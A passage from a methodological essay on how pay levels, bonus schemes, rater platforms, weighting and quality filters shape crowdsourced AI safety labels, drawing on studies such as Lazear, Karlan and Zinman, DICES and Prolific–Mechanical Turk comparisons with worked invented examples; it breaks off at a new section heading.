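One advertised price can mean different wages for different people. *Counting on Consensus* (2026) notes that flat payments leave slower or more careful raters with very low effective wages. If a task paid 20 cents per item, a rater who took a minute per item would earn $12 an hour, and one who took 90 seconds would earn $8. Huang, Fleisig and Klein (2023), in *Incorporating Worker Perspectives into MTurk Annotation Practices for NLP*, asked workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk for the lowest rate they would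 accept. The average of the 148 usable answers was $13.72 an hour and the median was $12. The survey paid about $15 an hour, so people whose minimum was higher probably didn't answer it. If reading in a second language slows people down, a flat price per item could leave many of them earning less than they would accept, and they would stop taking the work.

### Sorting and effort

Pay can affect who accepts the work, which labour economists call sorting, and how they do it, which they call effort. *Performance Pay and Productivity* (Lazear, 1996) is the classic attempt to separate the two. It studies a US company that replaces car windscreens. In 1994 and 1995 the company moved its installers from hourly wages to about $20 per windscreen, with a guaranteed minimum. Output per worker rose by 36%. Individual installers produced 20% more than they had before the change, so more effort by the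 same people accounts for about five ninths of the gain. Much of the rest probably came from sorting, as productive installers became more likely to stay and the company found it easier to hire others like them.

Both figures come from a regression on the logarithm of output. In ordinary percentages they are about 43% and 22%, which may be why Lazear (2000), the published version, reports a total of 44%.

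The split can be very different for another outcome. Paid sick leave at the company fell by almost 60%, but individual installers took almost as much as before. People who often took sick leave left, and the company hired people who seldom did. A manager who saw only the total might have concluded that the new pay scheme led individual workers to take less sick leave.

Lazear could follow individuals through the change, but nobody assigned the pay schemes at random. The company had new management and switched some areas earlier than others, so part of the gain may have other causes.

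### Advertised pay and actual pay

A two-stage experiment avoids that problem by randomising pay twice, once before people accept and once after. *Observing Unobservables* (Karlan and Zinman, 2007) used this design to study loans. A South African lender sent letters to 57,533 former clients, each with a randomly chosen interest rate. After a client applied and the lender approved the loan, a computer revealed the actual rate, which was lower than the letter's for 41% of the clients.

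If clients responded to different offers but ended up with the same interest rate, any difference in their repayment comes from selection, because they differ only in the offer that attracted them. The effect of the rate itself is the difference in repayment between clients who responded to the same offer but ended up with different rates.

For raters, the requester advertises either $8 or $12 an hour and then raises the pay to $12 for a random half of those who accepted $8. In this invented example, people from two demographic groups label the same items:

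| Advertised | Paid | Group A flags | Group B flags | Label gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $8 | $8 | 30% | 40% | 10 points |
| $8 | $12 | 33% | 43% | 10 points |
| $12 | $12 | 38% | 43% | 5 points |

In group A, the pay effect is 33 − 30 = 3 points, because the first two rows contain the same kind of people. The selection effect is 38 − 33 = 5 points, because the last two rows contain people who earn the same but accepted different offers. A requester who advertised $12 instead of $8 would see a rise of 8 points but could not tell how much came from each effect. In group B, the pay effect is also 3 points, but there is no selection effect. The higher rate therefore halves the label gap between the groups only by changing who joins from group A.

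A five-point difference in the average flag rate can come from a much larger difference between the raters who would accept $8 and those who would accept only $12. Suppose 30% of the people invited from group A accept $8 and 50% accept $12, and that everyone who would work for $8 would also work for $12. Then 60% of the $12 raters would also have accepted $8, and they flag 33% of items. For the average to be 38%, the other 40% of raters must flag about 46%.

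That calculation fails if places are limited. Workers told Huang and colleagues that very high pay attracts spammers, and that attentive people then rush to finish tasks before others take them all. The $12 pool might then consist mostly of the people who click fastest. Making both offers public creates another problem, because nearly everyone will choose the better one.

Ho, Suri and colleagues (2015), in *Incentivizing High Quality Crowdwork*, solved the second problem by recruiting in advance. They paid people five cents to agree to receive notices of future tasks, then assigned them at random to different pay schemes and showed each person only one. A requester could do the same and reserve a place for everyone invited.

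The design would also need about 450 raters per row in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a pay effect of 3 points. This assumes that each rater gives 50 labels and that raters vary as much as we assumed in the earlier example of two instruction versions.

### Why a surprise should only raise pay

The table has no row for raters who accept $12 and then receive $8. That row would show how people attracted by $12 work for $8, and whether the pay effect is the same for them. But cutting pay after people have accepted breaks a promise, and it can also bias the experiment. Chen and Horton (2016), in *Are online labor markets spot markets for tasks?*, found in a field experiment that online workers respond to proposed pay cuts by quitting, although a reasonable explanation can placate them. Those who stayed would no longer be a random sample of those who accepted $12, so selection would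 again be mixed with the effect of pay. Karlan and Zinman's lender likewise never charged more than its letters had offered.

A raise has to be a surprise. If word of it spreads on workers' forums, people will accept $8 in the hope of getting $12, and the two offers will attract more similar groups of workers. Karlan and Zinman checked that clients' decisions to apply were unrelated to the rate they would later receive, and found that nobody withdrew after approval.

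Even if raters don't learn about a raise until after they accept the work, it can cause problems, because they may treat it as a gift and work harder in return. In *When 3+1 > 4* (Gilchrist, Luca and Malhotra, 2016), 230 people spent four hours typing out distorted words. Some accepted $3 an hour and received it, some accepted $3 and then learned that they would get $4, and the rest accepted $4. The surprise raise increased output by 20%, but those hired at $4 did no better than those paid $3.

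Subtracting as in the table would give a pay effect of 20% and a selection effect nearly as large in the opposite direction. But there was little room for selection, because 95% of people with experience of the platform accepted the job, and those hired under the three arrangements had similar work histories. The surprise itself is a more likely explanation.

If a gift adds g points to the share of items flagged, the two-stage design overestimates the pay effect by g points and underestimates the selection effect by the same amount. With g = 2, group A's true pay effect would be 1 point instead of 3, and its true selection effect would be 7 points instead of 5. The total would still be 8 points.

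Other studies have not found a gift effect. Ho and colleagues asked people on Mechanical Turk to spot differences between pairs of images. Those who accepted 50 cents and then learned of an extra dollar did about as well as those who had accepted $1.50 from the start, and both did better than people who got only 50 cents. That task took about nine minutes, while the typing took four hours. *Estimating Social Preferences and Gift Exchange at Work* also reports little response to unexpected raises or cuts.

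A requester can reduce the risk by announcing the raise in neutral terms. Karlan and Zinman's loan officers said the computer had set the lower rate, whereas Gilchrist and colleagues told workers the budget was larger than expected.

Weighting by demographics may not substitute well for this design. Kim, Kim and Kim (2017), in *The Selection and Causal Effects of Work Incentives on Labor Productivity*, hired people with either a wage incentive or the prospect of a career, then gave a random half of each group the other incentive as well. Career prospects attracted better performers, but only wage incentives improved people's work. The workers' observable characteristics explained little of the difference in who joined. If the same is true of raters, matching a low-paid pool to the population by age, gender and education would leave most of the selection in place.

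### People who leave before the first label

Many people who accept a task leave before labelling anything, so what they learn about it after accepting can still change the pool of raters. Chandler and Kapelner (2012) showed this in *Breaking Monotony with Meaning* with 2,471 people from the United States and India who had accepted an image-labelling task on Mechanical Turk. The work and pay were the same for everyone, but a random third were told they would be marking tumour cells to help cancer researchers. Another third were told only that they would be marking "objects of interest". The rest were told the same, and also that the requester would throw their labels away.

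Everyone then had to watch an unpaid three-minute video and pass a quiz. These are the results:

| Description | Labelled at least one image | Labelled five or more |
|---|---|---|
| Helps cancer researchers | 80.6% | 45.6% |
| No purpose given | 76.2% | 37.1% |
| Labels will be discarded | 72.3% | 34.3% |

Giving a purpose clearly raised participation. The drop among people who knew their labels would be discarded was less certain (p = 0.057).

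An 8-point difference in participation limits how far selection can move an average. If everyone who would stay for discarded work would also stay for cancer research, then about 10% of those who labelled images for cancer research took part only because of the description. In a safety task with the same pattern, those extra raters would have to flag 30 percentage points more items than the others to raise the average by 3 points. This is possible if the description appeals to the same concern that the labels measure. For example, a description such as "Help us protect children from abuse" might keep people who are quick to see harm but have little effect on whether others stay.

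Participation was 85% in the United States and 67% in India. Chandler and Kapelner report that the description affected both countries equally (p = 0.97), but in one of their tables the research purpose raised participation by 5.1 points in the United States and lowered it by 2.3 points in India. These figures cannot average to the overall rise of 4.6 points, so one is probably a misprint.

People could also choose how many images to label, which matters when a requester averages over labels instead of raters. Indians were 47% of those who accepted the task and 41% of those who labelled an image, but they supplied 47% of the labels, because those who stayed labelled more images each than other raters did.

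Raters who knew that their labels would be discarded also put in less effort. The share of cells they marked accurately was 7 percentage points lower than among raters who were told no purpose. Chandler and Kapelner suspect that the people who left would have done even worse, in which case the true effect on effort is larger.

### Which way the labels move

Most experiments on pay measure accuracy, which requires a correct answer. Few have measured whether pay makes subjective safety labels stricter or more lenient.

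In *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025), raters on Prolific compared pairs of replies from PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset of human preferences about safety. They earned a bonus if they matched the known answers on two hidden test questions. For the other questions, the researchers kept only pairs on which a trained model was more than 90% confident, and scored raters against the preference already in the dataset. This design can reveal careless work but not whether the bonus changed anyone's standard of harm, because it left out the disputed cases and counted any disagreement with the earlier raters as an error.

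A political experiment comes closer, although it did not study safety. Andersen and Lau (2018), in *Pay Rates and Subject Performance in Social Science Experiments*, paid 364 people $2, $4, $6 or $8 to follow a simulated election campaign and vote. The share who voted for the Democratic candidate for the executive post was 66% at $2 and 68% at $8, and the participants' own politics did not differ detectably between rates. Andersen and Lau conclude that pay largely does not matter. But the 95% interval for the difference runs from about −12 to 16 points, so the effect could be as large as many label gaps. They also seem to have posted the rates on different days instead of assigning them at random. And because people knew the pay in advance, it could have affected both who took part and how much effort they made, and these effects could have offset each other.

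The results on accuracy suggest that pay might affect safety labels if spending longer on them changes the answers people give. In another experiment, Ho and colleagues asked 1,000 people to find 20 spelling mistakes in an article, and announced any bonus only after they had accepted the task. A $1 bonus for finding at least 75% of the mistakes that others found led people to find 1.3 more on average. Giving everyone the extra dollar regardless of how they did worked equally well. Bonuses did little or nothing to improve transcriptions of handwriting or accented speech, where people who spent longer did no better.

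Safety labelling probably contains both kinds of work. Reading slowly helps a rater notice the word "lynching" in a long conversation, so better pay could raise the share of "unsafe" labels by reducing oversights. Better pay should not change the judgement of a rater who has noticed the word and does not mind it.

Ho and colleagues also found that workers who were guaranteed their base pay if they found at least one mistake found 1.5 fewer mistakes than workers without the guarantee. They infer that workers ordinarily fear that a requester will reject poor work and refuse to pay. A rater with the same fear may try to guess which answer the requester wants when a question has no correct answer.

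### Bonuses for agreeing with others

When nobody knows the correct answer, some requesters pay raters for matching other raters. Suppose a rater earns a bonus b for giving the same label as another rater chosen at random, and expects a share q of the others to say "unsafe". The expected bonus is bq for "unsafe" and b(1 − q) for "safe", so "safe" pays better whenever q is below one half, even if the rater thinks the item is unsafe.

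In DICES, 70% of Black raters and 36% of White raters labeled the lynching reply "unsafe". If a pool that was one quarter Black and three quarters White labeled it honestly at those rates, 44.5% of the labels would be "unsafe". If everyone knew this and cared only about the bonus, everyone would answer "safe". The gap between the two groups' labels would fall from 34 points to zero and agreement would be perfect, even though no rater's opinion had changed.

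Most people wouldn't hide their opinion just for a bonus, and in this example they would gain little by doing so. Switching to "safe" gains a rater b(1 − 2q), where q is the share of raters who object to the item. Here that is about one cent for a ten-cent bonus, but if only 10% of raters object, it is eight cents. Raters with the rarest opinions therefore have the strongest incentive to hide them.

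Economists have designed bonuses that try to avoid this by paying more for a match on an unusual answer. One version divides the bonus by how common the answer generally is. In the following invented example, 20% of labels are "unsafe", so a match on "unsafe" pays 1/0.2 = 5 units and a match on "safe" pays 1/0.8 = 1.25. Raters treat their own reaction as a clue to how others will react:

| Rater's own view | Share of others expected to say "unsafe" | Simple bonus for "unsafe" / "safe" | Adjusted bonus for "unsafe" / "safe" |
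|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | 40% | 0.40 / 0.60 | 2.00 / 0.75 |
| Safe | 15% | 0.15 / 0.85 | 0.75 / 1.06 |

Both raters do best to answer "safe" under the simple bonus and to answer honestly under the adjusted one. But the adjustment depends on the first rater believing that other people's reactions resemble their own. A rater from a small group who knows that most of the pool reacts differently may find the reply unsafe but expect only 15% of the others to agree, in which case "safe" pays better under both schemes.

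Madjiheurem, Sintsova and Pu (2016), in *Qualitative Framing of Financial Incentives*, tested different plain-English descriptions of a bonus. On Mechanical Turk, 1,135 raters each chose the main emotion in ten tweets for 50 cents, with the chance of a 10-cent bonus. Just before they began, each saw one of six randomly assigned conditions for earning the bonus, such as showing extra effort, satisfying experts or agreeing with other workers. The wording made no detectable difference for easy tweets. For difficult ones, which included sarcasm and negated emotions, agreement was highest when the bonus required answers that "both agree with those of other workers and at the same time novel", and lowest when it rewarded extra effort.

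Madjiheurem and colleagues interpret this as better performance. However, they counted a label as correct if it was the most common label for that tweet among all the raters, or at least half as common as that label. Raters who read more carefully and raters who had become better at guessing the popular answer would both score higher on agreement and correctness. Every version offered a bonus, so the experiment does not show how any of them compares with ordinary pay.

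A requester could test whether an agreement bonus makes raters read more carefully or guess what most others will answer. The requester would randomly assign raters from two groups to receive either the bonus or the same amount unconditionally, and would announce the payment only after they had accepted the work. Some items would be long texts with an obvious hazard deep inside, and others would be short texts that the two groups tend to label differently. More careful reading should raise the share of "unsafe" labels on the long texts in both groups. Guessing should narrow the gap between the groups' labels on the short texts, mostly by moving the smaller group towards the larger.

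## Selection into platforms and rater pools

When a requester moves a task to another platform, the raters change as well as the pay. The screen they see, the entry checks and their experience of such work often change too. If the share of items labelled unsafe differs between the platforms, the requester can't tell from this difference alone which change caused it. The developer in the earlier example had the same problem after changing the pool and the task in the same year.

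### What differs between platforms

Most comparisons involve Amazon Mechanical Turk and Prolific. Chiang, Huang and Lee (2023) note in *Why We Should Report the Details in Subjective Evaluation of TTS* that Prolific requires workers to verify a phone number and a government ID, while Mechanical Turk may not. According to *Towards Filling the Gap in Conversational Search* (2023), Mechanical Turk's labelling screen is easy to customise, while Prolific offers fewer options.

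The same entry requirements can produce different participant pools on different platforms. *A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026) ran the same short survey on Prolific and Mechanical Turk, admitting only US participants with an approval rate above 98%. Software flagged 8% of the 50 Prolific participants and 83.7% of the 49 Mechanical Turk participants for machine-written answers. Closely related internet addresses appeared among 40.8% of the Mechanical Turk participants and none of the Prolific participants, so the Mechanical Turk participants may not have answered independently.

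Some raters get around a rule that they must live in the United States by using a remote desktop to operate a computer there from another country. Naderi and Cutler (2025), in *Ensuring Reliable Participation in Subjective Video Quality Tests Across Platforms*, followed 1,834 Mechanical Turk workers who were supposedly in the United States. Over six months, 68% of them used a remote desktop at least once. In a similar study of 3,180 people on Prolific, the figure was 3%.

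Remote desktops also change what raters see, because they compress the picture again. In a test of video quality, people who used one failed to notice severe freezing, perhaps because their own connection made every video stutter. Using a remote desktop therefore affects how people label as well as whether they are in the pool.

Labelling companies are a third source of raters. *Labeling instructions matter in biomedical image analysis* (2022) compares 156 workers at four companies with 708 on Mechanical Turk. The company workers made fewer severe errors on medical images (a median of 307 against 549), although Mechanical Turk workers had generally been labelling for longer. Adding pictures to the instructions cut severe errors by 34.4% at the companies and by 13.6% on Mechanical Turk. Instructions tested in one pool may therefore work differently in another.

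### Platforms as survey modes

Survey researchers know this problem well because many surveys now let some people answer online and interview others by telephone or face to face. *How can the use of different modes of survey data collection introduce bias?* (Tomova, Silverwood and colleagues, 2025) separates two consequences. Mode selection means different people answer in each mode. For example, younger people and those with more education are more likely to choose the web. A mode effect means the same person would answer differently in another mode. For example, people may admit to less drinking when an interviewer is present, and over the telephone they tend to pick one of the last options they hear.

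Labels can differ between rater platforms for two reasons. The platform effect is the difference between the labels that the same rater would give the same item on two platforms. Platform selection is the difference in who works on each platform.

One precaution is to compare raters only with others on the same platform, or to include the platform in a regression. Tomova and colleagues use causal diagrams to show when such adjustment helps.

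Suppose a researcher combines raters from two platforms to test whether people with strict values label more replies unsafe. Suppose also that values and labels are unrelated and the platforms attract the same kinds of people, but platform A's layout encourages people to agree with whatever they read. On A, 80% of raters give the strict answer to a question about values, and 80% label a borderline reply unsafe. On B, both figures are 20%. If the platforms supply equal numbers of raters, 68% of those who gave the strict answer call the reply unsafe, compared with 32% of the others. This 36-point difference comes entirely from the layouts and disappears within each platform. The platform is a confounder of the two recorded answers, so adjusting for it removes the bias.

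Now suppose that the layouts have no effect but people choose their platform. Of 400 people, half have strict values and half readily see harm, and the two traits are unrelated. Platform A attracts 80% of the people with both traits, 50% of those with one and 20% of those with neither. The rest choose B. These are the shares who readily see harm:

| | Everyone | Platform A | Platform B |
|---|---|---|---|
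| Strict values | 50.0% | 61.5% | 28.6% |
| Other values | 50.0% | 71.4% | 38.5% |
| Difference, in points | 0 | −9.9 | −9.9 |

The platform is now a collider, so adjusting for it creates a false association of about ten points. Recruiting only on platform A creates the same false association, as in the earlier example of raters who needed the money.

Tomova and colleagues expect most surveys to have both problems to some degree, so adjusting for the mode removes one bias and adds another. Researchers can sometimes avoid the second bias by measuring more variables. If raters' values and income affect their choice of platform, and income also affects their labels, adjusting for both income and platform removes the second bias. But if raters' readiness to see harm itself influences their choice of platform, adjusting for other causes is not enough. Tomova and colleagues advise against adjusting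 for the mode in that situation unless the influence is negligible.

### Separating the people from the platform

One remedy is to compare raters on the two platforms who share characteristics such as age and education, and to treat any remaining difference in their labels as the platform effect. These must be characteristics the platform can't change. Age qualifies, but a values score may not, because the platform's layout can affect how people answer the questionnaire. The method also assumes that people who share these characteristics would label alike if they worked on the same platform, whichever one they chose. This assumption is doubtful if people who hate reading abuse avoid a platform known for such work.

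A second way to separate platform effects from differences between raters is to have the same people label again on the other platform. Suppose raters on platform A call 26% of items unsafe and those on platform B call 40% unsafe. The requester then invites a random sample of A's raters to label on platform B, and they call 35% unsafe. The platform effect for A's raters is 9 points, and the other 5 points come from the difference between the two groups of raters.

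Tomova and colleagues note that such studies are rare, although the survey researchers Klausch, Schouten and others have used second interviews to correct mixed-mode surveys. The design works only if the first session does not influence the second and the raters who agree to return resemble those who do not. A requester can keep raters from reusing labels they remember by splitting the items at random and saving half for the second session. Comparing the first-session labels of returning and non-returning raters would show whether the two groups already differed. People who already work on both platforms offer a similar comparison.

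A requester can recruit everyone from one source and randomly assign each person to one platform. Each person uses only one platform, so a first session on another platform can't influence their labels. The difference in labels between the platforms is the platform effect for people from that source, provided that few refuse to open an account on their assigned platform.

The result can then help to correct other data. Tomova and colleagues recommend this approach because it requires no assumption about why people chose their mode. It does require the effect to be about the same in the new data, but the effect may differ between groups.

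Without such an estimate, a researcher can still ask how large a platform effect would have to be to explain a finding. In the example, explaining the whole difference between platforms would take an effect of 14 points. The largest difference between screen layouts in Kern and colleagues' experiment with tweets was 7.4 points, so layout alone is unlikely to explain all 14, though platforms also differ in other ways.

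### What weights can correct

Weighting deals with selection instead of the platform effect. Each rater's weight is their group's share of the population divided by its share of the pool. In this invented example, older people are underrepresented:

| | Share of pool | Share of population | Weight | Items flagged as unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older raters | 20% | 45% | 2.25 | 50% |
| Younger raters | 80% | 55% | 0.69 | 30% |

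Without weights, the pool flags 0.20 × 50 + 0.80 × 30 = 34% of items. With weights, it flags 0.45 × 50 + 0.55 × 30 = 39%. Weighting makes the estimate less precise because it relies heavily on a few older raters. If labels vary equally in both groups, 1,000 weighted raters give about as much information as 720 raters with equal weights.

Now suppose that older people who are not on the platform would flag 60% of items. If nearly all older people are off the platform, the true figure for the population is about 0.45 × 60 + 0.55 × 30 = 43.5%, so the weighted estimate is about 4.5 points too low. The weights don't show this error, because they depend on how many older people there are and would be the same whether those off the platform flagged 50% or 60%.

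Weighting by age does even less to correct the label gap between older and younger people, which is 20 points on the platform and 30 in the population. Every older rater has the same weight, so their average stays at 50% and the gap stays at 20 points.

Quotas don't remove selection into the platform either. DIVE's 30 demographic groups were nearly equal in size, but all the raters came from Prolific. South Asian women over 44 who use Prolific may judge images differently from those who don't.

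Detecting selection within a group requires labels from people outside the platform. If raters vary as much as in the earlier example of two instruction versions, a comparison of 40 older people from the platform with 40 from elsewhere would have an 80% chance of detecting a 10-point difference. Both groups should use the same screen, or the result would include a platform effect.

*KorNAT* (2024), a benchmark of Korean social values and general knowledge, gave more weight to groups underrepresented in its online survey. People aged 60 or over made up 19.96% of South Korea's population but only 11.47% of respondents, so weighting by age alone would count each older respondent about 1.74 times. Weighting helps only to the extent that older people who answer online surveys think like those who don't.

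Eckman and colleagues' simulation of weighting could not test that assumption, because simulated raters of the same type all behaved alike. They acknowledge this, and add that weighting reduces bias only if it uses characteristics related to the labels. Real raters may also misreport their characteristics.

Matching a sample to the population on one characteristic at a time may not be enough either. In an example from *Kpop* (2021), a sample has the right shares of women and graduates, but too many female graduates. Female graduates support a policy at a rate of 80% and everyone else at 20%, so support is 42.5% in the sample and 35% in the population. Weighting on sex and education separately does not correct the error, because both shares are already right, but weighting on each combination of the two removes it.

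But the number of combinations grows quickly, and *balance* (2023), a paper on a software package for weighting, warns that some may have too few respondents. Dividing each of DIVE's 30 groups by four levels of education and three political leanings would produce 360 combinations for 637 raters, an average of fewer than two raters per combination.

Weights are also specific to one round of data collection. *Struggles with Survey Weighting and Regression Modeling* (2007) describes seven surveys with the same design and target population. Across these surveys, the weight for men ranged from 1.10 to 1.27, relative to a weight of 1 for women. A developer who collects labels every year therefore has to recalculate the weights each time.

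### The same items on different platforms

Chiang and colleagues compared platforms using recordings of speech. They took 50 sentences, each read by a person and by three computer systems, and had raters score how natural each recording sounded from 1 to 5. Raters in the United States came from Mechanical Turk and Prolific, and a third group were students at the researchers' university in Taiwan. A later test of instructions included a second Prolific group with the same wording as the first. These are the average scores:

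| | Mechanical Turk | Prolific | Students | Prolific, second group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FastSpeech2 | 3.73 | 2.81 | 3.08 | 3.06 |
| Tacotron2 | 3.73 | 3.02 | 3.18 | 3.23 |
| VITS | 3.79 | 3.12 | 3.46 | 3.14 |
| Human speaker | 3.87 | 4.12 | 3.76 | 3.96 |

The best system scored within 0.08 points of the human speaker on Mechanical Turk, but a full point below the human speaker in the first Prolific group. If the required average were 3.5, all three systems would pass on Mechanical Turk and none would pass anywhere else. Layout cannot explain the difference between the two platforms, because the Prolific raters saw the same screen as the Mechanical Turk workers.

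The groups still differed in more than platform. Ninety people rated the recordings on Mechanical Turk, but the first Prolific group had only nine people, each of whom rated all 200 recordings. The two Prolific groups disagreed about which system was best, although the only reported difference in recruitment was that the second group had to have English as their first language. Some of the changes in ranking that Chiang and colleagues found may therefore depend on which nine people were recruited. The gap between the ratings of human and computer speech is stronger evidence of a platform difference, since it was large in both Prolific groups (1.00 and 0.73 points).

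Pools also differed within Mechanical Turk. Workers in the United Kingdom scored the best system 0.54 points below the human speaker, while workers in India scored it only 0.05 points below. In a separate test, 90 experienced workers heard ten pairs of recordings and chose the more natural one in each. More than half showed no consistent preference for the human speaker. They may have listened carelessly, had poor headphones or not minded the computer voices, but it is impossible to tell which from their scores.

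Naderi and Cutler have a better baseline, because they ran the same video test five times on each platform with different people. They had first excluded remote desktop users on Mechanical Turk. The average scores for each type and level of distortion correlated at 0.99 between runs on the same platform and 0.96 between platforms, so changing the platform made only slightly more difference than changing the people. But Prolific raters gave significantly lower scores to videos that froze.

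Two groups of raters can also differ in overall strictness even when their scores are highly correlated. If Prolific raters scored every video one point lower, the correlation would not change. Researchers should compare average safety labels as well, because a developer may need to know what share of replies people find unacceptable.

Agreement among raters has the same drawback. For *Towards A Reliable Ground-Truth For Biased Language Detection* (2021), Prolific raters labelled 1,700 news sentences that Mechanical Turk workers had already labelled for bias. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.144 on Prolific and 0.101 on Mechanical Turk, both close to chance. Neither figure shows which pool found more bias.

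### A change of language and a change of pool

*Pluralis v0.1* (Parrish, Shinde and colleagues, July 2026) is a safety benchmark covering six Asian countries and territories. Its prompts combine a harmless question with a harmless picture, such as "Should I gift this?" with a photograph of a clock. In Chinese, the phrase for giving a clock sounds like the phrase for attending a funeral. Raters judge whether an AI model's reply is safe and whether it is culturally appropriate.

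For South Korea, one pool handled the English prompts and another handled the Korean ones. These are the approximate values of Krippendorff's alpha:

| | English prompts | Korean prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Nine raters hired through a company | Above 0.9 | Not collected |
| Nine researchers who were also co-authors | Not collected | 0.5 |

Parrish and colleagues interpret the lower figure as a sign of diversity within South Korea, which is possible, but the people who disagreed had much in common. Eight of the nine were graduate students, their median age was 27, and they lived in Seoul or Daejeon. The hired raters, who agreed almost perfectly, were spread over more cities, and those who answered a survey had a median age of 35.

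The researchers may have disagreed more because they knew what the benchmark was for and looked for finer distinctions. The Korean prompts also came in formal, casual and rewritten versions, and the models answered them less well. An automated check found that 18.2% of the Korean replies were badly ungrammatical, compared with 1.7% of the English ones, and confusing replies could lead any rater pool to disagree.

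The missing figures would not be hard to collect, because the project required its hired raters to be bilingual. Each pool could label a random half of the items in each language. To keep the quality of the replies constant, the project could have the same replies translated into both languages instead of having the models write new ones.

### Experts and the public

Rastogi and colleagues report that the raters trained in safety policy called only 24% of the images unsafe by majority vote and missed many cases of bias that DIVE's Prolific raters noticed. This comparison is similarly confounded, because the trained raters' demographics are unknown. *Just a strange pic* (Wang, Díaz and colleagues, 2025) analyses the same Prolific raters' comments and acknowledges the same limitation.

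The way the researchers chose images also made the trained raters look more lenient. Each image had six votes, one from the person who submitted it as unsafe and five from trained raters. The researchers gave priority to images with three "unsafe" votes, and then to those with two. Since the submitter always voted "unsafe", only one or two of the five trained raters had voted "unsafe" on these images, so their majority vote was "safe".

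Suppose each trained rater has a 50% chance of calling a certain image unsafe. Five of them will cast exactly two "unsafe" votes 31% of the time, and the image will then enter the dataset with a "safe" majority. A new panel of five such raters would have an "unsafe" majority half the time. Part of the gap between the trained raters and the public would therefore probably disappear if new trained raters judged the same images. Some of it might remain, because two automated classifiers that were not used to choose the images also missed many cases of bias.

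The two groups also had different tasks. The trained raters had learned a safety policy, while the Prolific raters were told to refer to their "unique values" and "personal experiences", according to the instructions that Wang and colleagues reproduce. In Röttger and colleagues' terms, the Prolific task was descriptive, while a task based on policy training is closer to prescriptive. The Prolific raters could therefore have reported more bias even if they had been the same kind of people as the trained raters.

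Collecting the trained raters' demographics would allow comparisons between trained and untrained people from the same group. But people who go into policy work may differ from others in their group, and trained and untrained raters would still have received different instructions. Researchers can assign policy training, unlike lived experience. They could train a random half of each demographic group on Prolific, then ask everyone the same questions about the same images. This would show how much the training changes each group's labels and whether it narrows the gaps between groups.

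## Quality filters, dropout and careless answers

Selection continues after people have joined a platform and accepted a task. Requesters remove raters who fail attention checks, miss test questions with known answers or work too fast, and other raters quit before the end. These losses can change the gap in labels between groups if one group loses more people than another, or if the groups lose different kinds of people. But keeping everyone is not a safe alternative, because careless raters can also create a gap.

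### Whom DICES removed

Aroyo and colleagues removed 19 of their 123 raters after all the labelling was done. Subtracting the final counts from the original ones shows who they were:

| Group | Recruited | Removed | Share removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 61 | 14 | 23% |
| Women | 62 | 5 | 8% |
| Black | 29 | 6 | 21% |
| Asian | 26 | 5 | 19% |
| Multiracial | 16 | 3 | 19% |
| White | 30 | 5 | 17% |
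| Latine | 22 | 0 | 0% |

The difference between men and women has a p-value of about 0.02, though it is one of several comparisons that could be made from the table. Men may have worked less carefully, or the filter may have wrongly flagged honest men more often than honest women.

Aroyo and colleagues used speed as the main sign of poor work. The median time was 120 seconds, and they counted how often each rater took less than half, a third or a quarter of that. They also looked for raters who gave every conversation the same label. They made the final choice by hand and describe these signs as examples, without stating a cutoff.

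The same-label rule removes raters based on the labels they gave. It is reasonable for 350 conversations in which people were trying to provoke a chatbot, because even a rater who objects to only 5% of them would almost certainly object to at least one. In a ten-item task, that rater would have a 60% chance of objecting to none, so the rule would remove many honest, tolerant people.

Removing raters could have changed the gap between Black and White raters on the lynching conversation. Of the raters who stayed, 9 of 25 White raters and 16 of 23 Black raters called the reply unsafe. If all five removed White raters and none of the six removed Black raters had called it unsafe, the gap among everyone recruited would be 8.5 percentage points. If none of the removed White raters and all of the removed Black raters had, it would be 46 points. The published dataset still includes the removed raters'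 labels, so anyone can calculate the actual gap.

### Test questions with known answers

Many requesters mix in test questions that already have a reference label, and remove raters who often disagree with it. If the test questions are safety judgements, this filter selects on the outcome, because it removes people for giving the kind of label the study is meant to measure.

In an invented example, half of group A's raters are strict and flag 60% of items, and the other half flag 20%. Everyone in group B flags 30%. The reference labels come from a fairly tolerant expert, so only the strict raters are at risk of failing:

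| Strict raters who pass | Group A flags | Group B flags | Gap, A minus B |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 40% | 30% | +10 points |
| Half | 33% | 30% | +3 points |
| A third | 30% | 30% | 0 points |
| None | 20% | 30% | −10 points |

Even though everyone in the example works carefully, the filter can shrink, remove or reverse the gap. The raters who remain would also agree with one another more, which a requester could easily mistake for better work.

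A filter that checks raters against an expert can also favour strict raters. In DICES, the expert called a conversation unsafe and the crowd's majority called it safe in 30% of cases, while the reverse happened in 4%. A rater who always gave the majority's answer would therefore match the expert only 66% of the time. On a random sample of these conversations, that rater would fail a test that required 75% accuracy, the threshold in Goyal and colleagues' study of toxic comments. Their test avoided ambiguous cases about the two identity groups, which reduces the problem.

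Some requesters keep dissenting raters but give their labels less weight. Homan and colleagues trace this practice to a 1979 method that treats frequent disagreement as a reason for distrust. Giving the labels less weight moves the average in the same direction as removing the raters, but by less.

### Speed limits and approval rates

Filters that don't use the labels can also change who the raters are. Many requesters on Mechanical Turk admit only workers with an approval rate of at least 99%. A worker with one rejection in 50 tasks has a rate of 98% and is excluded, while one with 40 rejections in 5,000 tasks qualifies. This favours experienced workers, who may have grown used to abusive text. The "Masters" qualification is stricter still. Workers told Huang and colleagues that nobody has received it since 2019, so requiring it would exclude everyone who joined later.

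Workers can easily meet a minimum time without reading more carefully. In the same survey, 41.5% of workers said they spend the extra time on other things, and 22.4% said a requester had unfairly rejected their work for being too fast. Maximum times can exclude people who read slowly or think hard about difficult cases.

### When careless raters stay

Suppose, with invented figures, that two groups both truly flag 20% of items. In the first group 2% of raters answer at random, choosing "unsafe" half the time, and in the second group 20% do. The observed rates are:

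first group: 0.98 × 20 + 0.02 × 50 = 20.6%

second group: 0.80 × 20 + 0.20 × 50 = 26.0%

The gap of 5.4 points comes entirely from carelessness. More labels per rater would only make the false gap look more certain.

The layout of the task can make this worse. DICES counted a conversation as unsafe if the rater answered "yes" to any of sixteen questions. A rater choosing at random among "yes", "no" and "unsure" would answer "yes" at least once 99.8% of the time. The two groups in the example would flag 21.6% and 36.0% under that rule, a false gap of 14.4 points. Careless raters who click "no" throughout would instead lower their group's rate.

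Random answers can also make a real difference between groups look smaller. If two groups' true flag rates are 20% and 40%, and a fifth of each group answers a single safe-or-unsafe question at random, the observed rates are 26% and 42%, a gap of 16 points instead of 20.

### Raters who misstate who they are

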